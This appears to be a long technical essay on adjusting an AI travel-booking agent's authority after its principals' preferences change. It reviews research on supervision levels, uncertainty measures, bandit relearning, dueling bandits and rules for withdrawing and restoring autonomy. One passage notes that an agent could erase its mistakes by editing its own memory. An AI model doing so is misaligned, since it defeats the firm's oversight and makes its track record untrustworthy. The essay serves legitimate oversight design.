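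Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe robots that plan how much human involvement to have along with what to do. They use four levels:

1. *No autonomy*: a person performs the action.
2. *Verified autonomy*: the robot proposes an action and waits for approval.
3. *Supervised autonomy*: the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
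4. *Unsupervised autonomy*: no person takes part.

An autonomy profile lists the permitted levels for each action in each situation, and Basich and colleagues recommend a stricter profile where failure would be more serious. The robot learns how people are likely to respond at each level, then chooses the permitted combination of action and level with the lowest expected cost, which includes people's time. They define the system's "competence" as the level with the lowest expected cost if it knew exactly how people would respond, which is closer to authority in the sense used here.

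Supervision gives the travel firm a middle option. Say a manager looks over each ticket while the airline will still refund it. This costs 0.15, she catches 80% of the wrong tickets, and each one she catches costs 1 instead of 4. A supervised booking is then worth

p − (1 − p)(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) − 0.15 = 2.6p − 1.75.

| Competence | Acts alone | Supervised | Asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
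| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.19 | 0.50 |

Supervision is the best of the three options between about 0.87 and 0.94. The firm can reduce the agent's authority by one level if preferences drift slightly, but should reduce it by two after the overnight switch.

Basich and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. In its first episode, the robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By episode 150, it took 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to find close to the best level of autonomy everywhere it went.

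The proof that such a system settles on the right level assumes that people's feedback follows a fixed pattern. A regime change breaks this assumption, and the break is hard to detect because people give feedback only at the verified level, where they approve or reject proposals, and at the supervised level, where they override actions. A robot that takes 87.5% of its actions at the unsupervised level will learn almost nothing about a change in what people want. It needs an outside alarm to bring it down a level, and the alarm will take time to detect the change.

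When rejections do arrive, though, these systems handle them better than the agent that blames its manager. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that judges a crossing only by the number of nearby vehicles, while the person approving it also considers visibility. Her consistent answers look random to the robot, and it ends up with less autonomy. A manager's decisions to approve some direct flights and reject others would look just as random to the travel agent until it took price into account. A system that responds to puzzling feedback by asking more often will ask some unnecessary questions, but it at least reduces its autonomy when it should.

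### Should less certainty always mean less authority?

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats authority as a number α between 0 and 1, the weight an organisation gives the AI's recommendation when combining it with one from an independently validated process. This suits the paper's application, an investment portfolio, which can be divided proportionally. A single plane ticket can't be divided, but the travel firm could let the agent handle, say, 40% of its bookings.

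The organisation doesn't know which of several conditions it is in, so it assigns each one a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. From these, Dixon computes a measure of governance uncertainty called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C.

H is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and previous probabilities, so it is large when beliefs have just changed. C is the expected loss under the current probabilities.

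Dixon proves that, with everything else equal, the best level of authority never rises as BaR rises. The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the organisation's objective includes a penalty of λ × α × BaR, so the penalty for giving the agent authority increases with uncertainty. The other is that future benefits don't offset this penalty, as they might if letting the agent try some bookings was the quickest way to learn what the firm wanted. The theorem is a useful check that the policy behaves as intended, but it shouldn't persuade a critic who doubts that uncertainty should reduce authority, because that assumption is built into the penalty.

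Applying the measure to a change of preferences raises another difficulty. Suppose the two conditions are that the firm wants speed and that it wants low cost, and that, compared with always being right, acting alone loses 0.25 per booking under the first and 2.0 under the second.

| Stage | Probability of low cost | H | D | C | BaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, before the change | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
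| First complaints | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Settled, after the change | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.28 |

BaR rises sharply when the complaints arrive, as the firm wants. It then falls by almost 90% once everyone is sure about the new policy, even though the agent is still booking by its old rules and its competence is still 0.60. Certainty that preferences have changed doesn't make the agent able to satisfy them. A firm that set the agent's authority by BaR alone would mistakenly return authority at this point. The theorem doesn't imply that it should, because the theorem holds everything except BaR equal, and Dixon's objective also includes expected value.

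Dixon also proves that if an AI reports more confidence but the evidence, its recommendations and its measured reliability stay the same, its authority should stay the same too. This follows almost immediately from the set-up, because reported confidence isn't a separate term in the objective. It is still a good rule for a stale agent, which keeps reporting 95% confidence after the switch.

### When nobody answers

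An agent that must ask a person for a decision depends on that person answering. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a research group at the University of Southern California that relied on software assistants to reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which learned from examples when to decide and when to hand a decision to its user.

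At first, an assistant that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for a reply, which left colleagues sitting in meeting rooms when the user never answered. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third, following a rule it had learned correctly, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

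Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, which plans who decides, in what order, and for how long. The strategy may also include actions that allow more time for a decision, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. The value of a decision made at time t is its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting until then, and the assistant chooses the sequence with the highest expected value. The researchers used this version of the assistant around the clock for several months, and it made many thousands of decisions about autonomy that they judged sensible.

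In the travel firm example, the penalty for asking the manager has so far been a flat 0.5. Suppose it consists of 0.2 for the manager's attention and 0.1 for each hour of waiting while fares rise, with an average wait of three hours. If the agent asks just before a long weekend and the answer takes 60 hours, the penalty is 6.2. Asking is then worth 1 − 6.2 = −5.2, and even a stale agent does better by acting alone, at −1.0.

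The firm can avoid both of these bad options if the agent may hold the fare. If a hold costs 0.3 and stops the price from rising, asking costs 0.5, as before, and is worth 0.5. This is a strong argument for letting the agent keep taking reversible actions while its authority is reduced. When time runs out, the fallback should be a hold or a refundable ticket. Returning the decision to the agent may be reasonable in ordinary times, but after a change of preferences the agent is the party most likely to be wrong.

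Some tasks can't safely be stopped halfway. Basich and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car that has to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. The car must ask for permission before it pulls out. Once it is in the lane, it may not stop to wait for an answer, and a person has to supervise and take over if necessary.

An office agent can be in the same position. Suppose the travel agent has cancelled a traveller's old ticket and is about to buy a new one when the alarm goes off. If the firm blocks all purchases, the traveller is stranded, which might be worth −8, whereas letting a stale agent finish is worth −1.0. The off-switch game leaves out this case because it sets the value of stopping at zero. The firm should immediately withdraw the agent's permission to start new tasks but let tasks in progress reach a safe stopping point, under supervision if anyone is available.

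### When managers are out of practice

The person who takes over from the agent may be worse at the task than she used to be. If she has left bookings to an agent for two years, she may no longer know what a reasonable fare to Madrid is.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how this could happen. A person has a skill level s and delegates a share r of tasks to an AI with skill a, all between 0 and 1. Over time,

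ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − r)(1 − s) − d × r × s],

dr/dt = k × r(1 − r)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, the person's skill grows when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them, with a strength set by d. In the second, she delegates more whenever the AI performs better than she does, at a speed set by k.

If a person delegated a fixed share of her tasks to an AI, her skill would settle at a single level. With d = 2, that level would be 0.54 if she delegated 30% and 0.05 if she delegated 90%. When the share responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes: she becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or she loses the skill and delegates everything. With d = 2, if she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, she moves towards the second outcome when she initially delegates more than a third of her tasks. A more capable AI makes that outcome more likely because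 less initial delegation is enough to cause it. The results can look good for a long time because the AI's work hides her decline in skill.

Huang and Vishnoi don't fit their theoretical model to data on real people, though they cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better with AI help but retained less or scored worse once it was gone. The model's extreme outcomes shouldn't be taken literally, and reviewing a booking may take less skill than making one. But a firm's managers are most likely to be out of practice if its agent did well for years, which is also when the agent will have gained the most authority.

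If managers lose skill, they choose an acceptable ticket less often, which lowers q. At q = 0.7, asking them is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 = −1.0, the same as letting the stale agent act alone, so reducing the agent's authority would gain nothing.

However, the manager still knows that she wants to spend less. She may have lost the ability to choose a ticket that suits that goal, but the agent can still compare fares well. Instead of asking her to pick a flight, it could ask how much money an extra hour of travel should save. That question takes less practice to answer, and one answer covers many trips.

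## Relearning preferences under reduced authority

Taking decisions away from an agent limits the damage it can do, but it may also stop the agent from learning what the principal now wants. Suppose the travel firm responds to the alarm by letting the agent book only those trips on which the fastest ticket is also the cheapest, while managers book the rest. The agent gets 95% of its remaining bookings right whether the firm wants speed or low cost, so it can't learn from the results which one the firm wants, even after another 1,000 bookings.

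The firm can avoid this by having the agent propose a ticket for each trip it no longer books, or just by showing it which ticket the manager buys. Either way, the agent can keep learning while its authority is reduced.

### Dual control

Around 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum gave the name *dual control* to the problem of steering a system while still learning how it behaves. Each action produces a result now and also provides information that can improve later decisions. If b is what the agent currently believes, and b′ is what it will believe after seeing the outcome of action a, the best action solves

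V(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + E[V(b′)] },

where r is the expected immediate value and V is the value of all decisions from that point on. Solving this exactly is rarely feasible, because the agent would have to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Practical methods approximate the second term.

An agent that ignores the second term can repeat a mistake indefinitely. Suppose the travel agent is 97% sure that the firm still wants speed, and must book a trip on which the fastest and cheapest tickets differ. The fast ticket is acceptable with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.92, so acting alone is worth 0.61 and asking is worth 0.50. If only this booking mattered, the agent shouldn't ask. But if the firm has switched to low cost, every fast ticket on such a trip is worth −4, while an agent that knew about the switch would average 0.75. Asking lowers the expected value of this booking by 0.11. If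 the agent wouldn't otherwise find out about the switch, asking also raises the expected value of each similar later trip by 0.03 × 4.75 = 0.14, so one such trip is enough to justify asking.

*PEARL* includes a small simulation of this trap. Ten simulated users choose among the same ten options, and after some training all their preferences reverse. A greedy learner, which always picks the option it predicts to be best, keeps picking one the user used to prefer. It gets poor results but no information about the other nine options. At the third round of training after the reversal, its average reward was 0.711, below the 0.776 from picking at random. A learner that tried options it was uncertain about more often for users it had recently predicted badly reached 0.848.

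### What the agent learns from each action

Suppose the travel agent thinks the firm is equally likely to want speed or low cost. The table compares five actions by what they earn on the current trip and how many bits of information they provide about the firm's preference. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When the two tickets differ, the one that matches the firm's preference is acceptable 95% of the time and the other is never acceptable.

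| Action | Fastest and cheapest ticket | Worth now | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the firm wants speed or low cost, then book | Differ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Propose the fast ticket, which the manager approves or corrects | Differ | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Book the cheap ticket with free cancellation, and someone checks it | Differ | −0.05 | 0.86 |
| The same, but the agent learns only from complaints | Differ | −1.31 | 0.08 |
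| Book the ticket | Same | 0.75 | 0 |

The agent learns nothing about the manager's preferences from making the most valuable booking. Asking her the general question is worth less on this trip than making a proposal, because the agent can still pick a bad cheap ticket, but her answer applies to every later trip. The question's value also depends heavily on her answering correctly. If she misstates the policy 10% of the time, the agent gains only 0.53 bits of information from her answer.

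An agent learns as much from a reversible trial as from a proposal only if someone checks the result. When travellers complain about only one in five wrong bookings, the agent learns about a tenth as much, and the firm pays the full price of most mistakes because nobody cancels them in time. Trials therefore make most sense when nobody is available to answer a proposal, or when people can't tell what they want until they try it. For example, a manager may honestly say she would accept a stopover to save €80, then change her mind after her first night in an airport.

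Proposals can also show how strong the firm's preferences are. If the manager turns down a direct flight for one that takes two hours longer and costs €60 less, she values an hour of travel at no more than €30. That is more useful than knowing she prefers "low cost", which could mean saving €10 or €500.

### Erasing, discounting and overwriting

New evidence helps only if the agent stops relying on the old evidence that contradicts it. The simplest remedy is to erase everything the agent has learned about the firm, but this discards much that is still true. In the earlier example of 50 equally busy routes, the switch to low cost made 20 of the agent's 50 rules wrong. If the firm erased everything, the agent would have to relearn the 30 rules that still worked, along with unrelated facts such as who needs an aisle seat.

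Discounting is gentler, but at the earlier rate of 2% per booking, the agent effectively remembers only about 50 bookings. Spread over 50 routes, that is one booking per route, too few to learn anything reliable about any of them. A window of the last 500 bookings gives ten per route, but old bookings outnumber new ones for the first 250 bookings after the switch.

The agent could instead overwrite only the rules that fail, as PRECEPT does, which keeps the 30 good rules. Reduced authority makes the stale rules much cheaper to find. If the agent proposes tickets for managers to approve, checking all 50 routes once costs 25 in managers' time, whereas discovering the 20 stale rules through wrong purchases costs 80.

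*PEARL* applies the idea of overwriting to a learner that generalises from features instead of storing separate rules. Its learner is a *contextual bandit*, a program that repeatedly picks one option for a given user and sees the result for that option alone. It scores each option k for user u by

μₖ + γ × εᵤ × σₖ,

where μₖ is the predicted reward, σₖ is the uncertainty of the prediction and εᵤ is a running average of recent prediction errors for that user. The constant γ sets how much the learner explores. While predictions are accurate, εᵤ stays small and the learner simply picks what looks best. When errors rise, it tries more uncertain options.

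In an ordinary bandit of this kind, the uncertainty σₖ can only shrink as data accumulate, so a learner that has seen thousands of approved direct flights stays confident about them. PEARL restores some uncertainty after any error larger than the user's recent average, but only along the combination of features involved in the error. If a user rejected a fast ticket, the travel agent would become less sure about the trade-off between speed and price but stay confident that people want hotels near their meetings.

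Selective forgetting can add much less uncertainty than uniform discounting when few preferences change. If s out of d feature dimensions have changed and the learner is about equally confident in all d, uniform discounting adds d/s times as much uncertainty for the same effect on the changed dimensions. If five of 128 dimensions have changed, it adds about 26 times as much.

### How well selective forgetting works

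The main test of PEARL used ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models. After initial training, the researchers reversed every rating for half of the people, so that the answer each of them had rated best became the worst. The learners then picked one of four answers and saw its rating in each of ten rounds. The table gives average rewards after the tenth round.

| Treatment of old knowledge | Average reward |
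|---|---|
| No updates after the change | 0.541 |
| Pick at random | 0.542 |
| Keep a window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Discount all confidence by 1% per step | 0.581 |
| Update predictions but never explore (greedy) | 0.601 |
| Discount all confidence by 0.1% per step | 0.614 |
| Explore after errors, but keep all confidence | 0.616 |
| Reset all confidence when average error is high | 0.621 |
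| Explore after errors and forget selectively (PEARL) | 0.641 |
| Best available answer every time | 0.875 |

Selective forgetting did better than every alternative but still fell well short of the best available answers. Forgetting too quickly was worse than keeping all confidence, and shorter windows did worse still, scoring 0.547 for 500 interactions and 0.544 for 200. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy learner 0.684, so PEARL's readiness to explore lowered its score by only about 0.003.

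The experiment again shows that more training before a reversal can lower the final score. PEARL's final score was 0.664 when it trained on a quarter of the data before the reversal and 0.627 when it trained on three-quarters.

These results are weaker evidence for selective forgetting than they may appear. The theory concerns one person who changes some preferences and keeps others, but the test reversed every rating for some people and none for the rest. It therefore shows that a learner can relearn the preferences of users who changed without disrupting what it learned about the others, but not that it can update only some of one person's preferences. Each round also replays the same interactions, so the number of rounds doesn't translate directly into a number of new decisions.

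Exploration pays off sooner when more users have changed their preferences. After one round, PEARL trailed the greedy learner by 1.3 points when a quarter of users had reversed their preferences. The two were about level when half had, and PEARL led by 4.7 points when three-quarters had.

In the gradual test described earlier, PEARL scored lower than the greedy learner during the three rounds when preferences were changing, with 0.648 against 0.664 in the first round and 0.595 against 0.603 in the third. It overtook the greedy learner in the fourth round and finished with 0.641 against 0.605. The scores appear to be running averages from the start of the test. If so, exploration had made up for all of its earlier losses by the fourth round.

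Almost all of that gain came from exploration. A version without selective forgetting finished at 0.639, only 0.2 points behind, whereas the gap after the abrupt reversal was 2.5 points. A firm that expects gradual drift should probably worry more about whether its agent tries alternatives than about how it forgets.

### Resampled preferences at round 250

Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, ran a similar test on agents that choose tools for a user. Their simulation has 50 users, who prefer some tools to others, and 60 tools in ten fields, including six tools for ordering coffee. Nine requests in ten don't name a tool, so the agent must learn the user's preference from whether the user was satisfied. Each user makes 500 requests. In one version, the researchers drew new preferences for every user at round 250, then tested the agents on them after round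 500.

The best agent in the stable version uses a bandit that favours tools it has rarely tried. It uses a language model to identify the field and to check whether the user has named a tool. If the user has, the agent picks that tool instead of the bandit's choice. The table gives the percentage of test requests on which each agent picked the right tool.

| Agent | Stable preferences | New preferences at round 250 |
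|---|---|---|
| Language model with no memory | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| Language model that sees the user's five latest successes in the field | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| Picks the tool with the highest success rate | 33.5 | 17.9 |
| The same, unless the user names a tool | 42.2 | 29.6 |
| Explores rarely tried tools, unless the user names one | 45.6 | 41.6 |

The exploring agent kept 91% of its accuracy. The agent that followed past success rates alone did worse after the change than a language model with no memory, and only slightly better than guessing among six tools. A memory of five successes was short enough that the change did not affect it, but it was hardly better than no memory in either version. All percentages are low partly because the simulated users vary their choices, so even an agent that knew a user's favourite tool would often be wrong.

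Gan and colleagues attribute the recovery to the bandit's uncertainty bonus, which favours other tools once an old favourite starts to fail. But the bandit had handled only about 25 requests per user and field before the change, so the old results were easy to outweigh. Because it never discounts old results, it would probably recover much more slowly after 1,000 requests. The researchers recommend discounting old results or using only recent ones when preferences drift.

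Two of their other tests are relevant to an agent that acts less and so receives less feedback. With stable preferences, removing half of the feedback reduced the exploring agent's accuracy from 45.6% to 42.8%, while reversing a random fifth reduced it to 37.4%. Missing answers slow the agent's learning, and wrong answers also mislead it. The travel firm would therefore do better to have managers consider ten proposals a day carefully than click through twenty.

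### Why well-chosen questions can fail

If managers have time for only a few questions, the agent can choose the most informative ones, a method called *active learning*. This works well while preferences are stable. Suppose the agent needs to learn how much the firm will pay to save an hour of travel, somewhere between €0 and €160. It asks whether €80 is acceptable, then keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range. If the true figure is €105, four answers narrow it down to between €100 and €110.

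Now the firm switches to low cost and will pay only €20. The agent next asks whether €105 is acceptable, then €102.50, and the answer is no both times. It can continue like this indefinitely, converging on €100, because each question tests only the range that its old answers left open. If it asked about a random price instead, that price would fall between €20 and €100 half the time, and a refusal there would contradict what the agent believed.

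Practical methods don't rule out the other prices entirely, but they have a similar weakness. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who compare pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each simulated person weighted features like years waiting or number of dependants, and changed those weights once in a series of up to 50 comparisons. Some switched to judging by a single feature, others began to consider more features, and the rest adopted entirely new weights.

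The researchers compared random questions with two active learning methods. One asks about the pair closest to the boundary between the two predicted answers. The other is Bayesian and picks the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the person's weights. Both beat random questions before the change. With five features, the Bayesian method also recovered well, beating random questions within about 20 comparisons even when the weights changed completely. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse.

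A late change hurts more because the learner has already collected many old answers, which distort its estimate of the person's preferences and determine what it asks next. Asking random questions avoids the second problem but not the first, since every learner in the experiment weighted old and new answers equally. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well active learning would work if it discounted old answers.

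The people in this study were simulated, but real people's moral judgements also seem to change. Keswani and colleagues cite an earlier kidney-allocation study in which participants made 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Many gave noticeably different weights to the patients' features from one day to the next. On some repeated comparisons, 10 to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. A learner has to distinguish this inconsistency from a real change of mind.

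### Asking where approval is uncertain

Permissions can be learned in the same way as preferences. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and estimates the probability that a supervisor would approve each action. The program allows actions that are likely to be approved, blocks those that are unlikely to be, and refers the rest to the supervisor. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar actions get similar answers. If the supervisor approves writing a file to one folder, the estimated probability of approval for writing to a similar folder rises.

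The design allows for changing preferences. Two decisions made |t − t′| steps apart influence each other in proportion to exp(−|t − t′|/λ), so old approvals gradually lose weight, and they lose it faster when λ is smaller. Ou also suggests adding a changepoint detector for abrupt changes.

In a simulation with 18 tools and 1,500 decisions, the supervisor's tolerance changed abruptly at decision 750. During a phase that included the change, the program decided 68% of actions without asking, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct. Over the phases that Ou scored, it asked 508 questions, compared with 940 if the supervisor had reviewed everything.

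However, the agent's questions were no more informative than random ones. When it asked about the cases where approval was most uncertain, it predicted the supervisor's decisions correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% when it asked the same number of random questions. That difference is within the variation between runs. But random questions also did better in a version where preferences didn't change, by 83.9% to 80.6%, so changing preferences can't be the only reason the agent's choice of questions didn't help.

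Ou's explanation for the result is that the program stops asking about an action once it is confident about it. If the supervisor's tolerance then changes, nothing prompts a new question. Fading evidence should eventually lower that confidence and bring the action back into the uncertain range, but in the simulation this evidently didn't happen soon enough to help.

The changing moral preferences exposed the same weakness. PEARL partly avoids it by letting surprising errors restore uncertainty, but an error can do that only if the agent sees it. The travel agent should therefore ask most of its questions where it is uncertain and reserve some, perhaps one in five, for randomly chosen trips. It should also date the answers it receives, so that when a new answer contradicts an old one, it discounts the old one instead of averaging the two.

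### Learning only from comparisons

Managers often find it easier to choose between two tickets than to say what an hour is worth. Researchers study learning from such choices as the *dueling bandit* problem. At each step t, the learner picks two of K options, i and j, and sees only which one the person prefers. Let δₜ(a, b) be the probability that option a beats option b at that step, minus one half. If a*ₜ is the option that beats all the others at that step, the learner's *dynamic regret* over T steps is

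DR(T) = Σₜ ½[δₜ(a*ₜ, iₜ) + δₜ(a*ₜ, jₜ)].

If the learner shows the best ticket next to one that loses to it 80% of the time, the regret for that step is (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15. The regret is dynamic because the standard changes with the person's preferences. Static regret compares the learner with the single option that would have been best over the whole period, so an agent that kept booking fast tickets could score well on it long after the firm stopped wanting them.

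*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) shows how this regret grows with the number of changes. Let S be the number of stable periods, which is one more than the number of changes. If the learner knows S in advance, its regret grows at most in proportion to √(SKT), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better. If it doesn't know S, the guarantee weakens to S√(KT).

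With ten options and 10,000 decisions, and ignoring the constants, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Stable periods | Number known in advance | Number unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 316 |
| 4 | 632 | 1,265 |
| 16 | 1,265 | 5,060 |

The largest possible regret over 10,000 decisions is 5,000, so the last figure guarantees nothing. For gradual drift, Saha and Gupta take the largest change in any pair's win probability at each step and add these changes up to get a total, V. With K options and T decisions, regret grows in proportion to (VK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so eight times as much drift doubles the regret.

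An agent serving a firm won't know in advance how often the firm will change its mind. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) asked when a learner can do well without that knowledge. They count only *significant* shifts, after which no option has stayed acceptable. An option stops being acceptable if its total shortfall compared with the best option reaches √(Kn) over some stretch of n steps, where K is the number of options. With three options and 300 steps, that threshold is 30.

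They give an algorithm that needs no warning of significant shifts. Under two conditions, its regret grows in proportion to √(KLT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is one more than the number of significant shifts. Both conditions apply when a person ranks A above B and B above C. Her preference for A over C must be at least as strong as her preference for A over B and her preference for B over C, but no stronger than those two added together.

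Without both conditions, tracking can be impossible. For example, an agent might have to choose between a fast ticket, a cheap ticket and one in between. On trips when the manager wants speed, she always prefers the fast ticket to the cheap one, but is almost indifferent between the middle ticket and either of the others. On other trips her preferences are exactly reversed. If both kinds of trip are equally likely and the agent can't tell them apart, then in any comparison she is equally likely to prefer either ticket. The middle ticket is always nearly as good as the best one, so no significant shift occurs. But the agent can't identify it as the safe choice, because the comparisons would look identical if one of the other tickets were the safe one.

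Suk and Agarwal prove that any algorithm's regret in the worst case of this kind is at least T/8, or 1,250 over 10,000 decisions. This is consistent with the earlier guarantees, which allow for very large regret when preferences change as often as they do here, on about half of all trips.

More comparisons wouldn't help the travel agent in that situation, but asking the manager to explain her choices might. If she said that she wants speed for client visits and low cost for internal meetings, the agent could predict her choices from the purpose of the trip. Until it has that explanation, it should keep asking about each ticket.

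Dynamic regret is also stricter than a firm needs for an agent that only makes proposals. It counts both options against the learner, which makes sense for a search engine that mixes two sets of results on one page. But a manager who sees two tickets buys the better one and spends only a few seconds on the other. An advantage of relearning under reduced authority is that the agent can show an unfamiliar option without making anyone travel on it.

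### When the person's reliability changes

So far the agent has been learning what the firm wants from people whose reliability is fixed, but it also has to learn when to rely on them. Machine-learning researchers call this *learning to defer*. A system estimates how often it and a human expert are right on each kind of case, then passes the expert the cases where the expert should do better. Those estimates become outdated if the expert's reliability changes.

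Suppose, as before, that the manager is out of practice and picks an acceptable ticket only 70% of the time, so asking her is worth −1.0 per booking. Once the agent's competence reaches 0.65, acting alone is worth −0.75, so it stops asking her. Over the next month she gets back into practice on bookings she handles herself, and her accuracy rises to 95%. Asking her would now be worth 0.25, which is 1.0 more than acting alone. But because the agent no longer asks her, its record of her accuracy is still 70%.

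The agent could avoid this by sending her one booking in 20 even when it would not choose her based on its record. While she is still at 70%, the firm loses about 0.01 per booking on average this way, compared with the 1.0 per booking it would lose if the agent missed her improvement.

Someone else has to judge those bookings, because a disagreement between the agent and the manager could mean that her accuracy has changed, that the firm's preferences have changed again, or that the agent has learned the wrong preferences. The firm could have a second manager choose tickets for the same trips without seeing the first manager's choices. The agent should revise its beliefs about the firm if both managers reject its ticket and pick similar alternatives, and its beliefs about the first manager if only she rejects it.

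## Deciding when to restore authority

Once the travel agent has relearned what the firm wants, every further question it asks wastes a manager's time. But the firm can't observe the agent's competence directly, so it has to decide when to let the agent book alone again based only on which proposals managers approve and which they correct.

The simplest rule is a fixed waiting period, such as 60 bookings or three months. This suits a restriction with a known end, like a spending freeze that expires with the quarter. It works poorly after a regime change, because the period ends on schedule whether or not the agent has learned anything. The firm could instead restore authority once the agent's estimated competence passes a threshold, such as 0.90, above which acting alone is worth more than asking. It could also wait for an unbroken run of approved proposals, which requires no statistics.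 Or a person could review the record and sign off, considering facts the other methods miss, such as a new travel policy due next month.

### Counting approvals in a row

Suppose the firm restores authority after k approvals in a row, and any rejection sets the count back to zero. If each proposal is acceptable with probability p and managers judge correctly, the average number of proposals the agent needs is

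(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ).

To derive this, call the average Eₖ. The agent first needs a run of k − 1, which takes Eₖ₋₁ proposals on average, and then makes one more. That proposal either completes the run or, with probability 1 − p, sends the agent back to the start, so

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ.

The formula comes from starting at E₀ = 0 and solving for each k in turn. The table shows its results for a competent agent, an agent at the break-even point and an agent that is not ready.

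| Run required | Competence 0.95 | Competence 0.90 | Competence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 19 | 42 |
| 20 | 36 | 72 | 429 |
| 30 | 73 | 226 | 4,034 |

A run of 10 is too short to be safe. An agent with a competence of 0.80 has an 11% chance of completing it on the first attempt, compared with about 1% for a run of 20. If the requirement rises from 10 to 20, the competent agent needs 23 more proposals on average to qualify, and the unready agent takes ten times as long. These averages assume that competence stays constant, so they don't apply directly to an agent that is still learning.

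The firm should count only trips on which the old and new preferences lead to different tickets. When the fastest ticket is also the cheapest, even the stale agent gets 95% of its proposals right. If the run included only those trips, the stale agent would complete a run of 20 after 36 proposals on average without having learned anything, just as a competent agent would.

Requiring an unbroken run of approvals discards evidence, because one rejection after 19 approvals resets the count to zero. A better rule is to use a CUSUM test in the opposite direction, to detect when the agent has become competent. A rejection provides about eight times as much evidence as an approval for distinguishing a competence of 0.95 from one of 0.80. The agent could therefore gain one point for each approval, lose eight for each rejection, with a minimum score of zero, and regain its authority at 35 points. An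 agent at 0.95 would regain authority sooner under this rule, after 58 proposals on average instead of the 73 needed to get 30 approvals in a row. An agent at 0.80 would take longer, about 4,600 proposals instead of 4,034.

### Why return takes longer than contraction

An estimate of competence can fall quickly and recover slowly even if it gives approvals and rejections equal weight. Earlier, an agent that discounted its past evidence by 2% with each booking saw its estimate fall below 0.90 only 8 bookings after the switch. Suppose the estimate has since settled at 0.60, and the agent then relearns everything at once. After m more proposals, its estimate is

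0.95 − 0.35 × 0.98ᵐ.

This takes about 96 proposals to climb back above 0.90, twelve times as long as the fall.

The difference comes from the position of the threshold. The two levels are 0.35 apart, and the estimate has to fall only 0.05 to reach the threshold but rise 0.30 to get back to it. The estimate also moves more slowly as it nears its new level. When mistakes are more harmful, the threshold is closer to the competent agent's level, so the return takes even longer. A long restriction therefore doesn't show that someone deliberately made the rule harsh.

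The agent regains its authority faster if the firm detects the switch quickly. If the firm restricts the agent 12 bookings after the switch and the agent relearns immediately, its estimate has fallen only to about 0.87, and it needs about 20 proposals to get back above 0.90.

The firm could also drop evidence that no longer applies to the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is still valid from evidence that still applies. Last month's rejection of a direct flight is still valid, but it is of little use in judging an agent that has since stopped preferring direct flights. The same reasoning rules out the approvals from before the switch. In Shajari's framework, an agent doesn't automatically keep its earlier authority after a significant change in what it has learned.

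If the firm starts a fresh record, it could restore authority after 29 proposals without a mistake, or after 46 with one mistake. An agent exactly at the break-even point would have less than a 5% chance of doing that well. But the agent must not be able to start a fresh record itself, because it could then erase each mistake by making a small change to its memory.

### Separate thresholds for losing and regaining authority

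If the firm uses 0.90 both to withdraw and to restore authority, an agent whose true competence is about 0.90 will keep losing and regaining it. When the agent's estimated competence is 0.901, one rejection lowers the estimate to 0.883 and the agent loses its authority. Eight approvals in a row bring the estimate back above 0.90, until the next rejection. Each switch disrupts the managers, who have to make time for approvals and then reorganise again.

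Separate thresholds for losing and regaining authority prevent this repeated switching. Say the agent loses its authority below 0.87, regains it above 0.93, and keeps whatever authority it has in between. It would take four rejections in a row for an agent that has just regained its authority to lose it again. Engineers call this use of two thresholds *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every minute.

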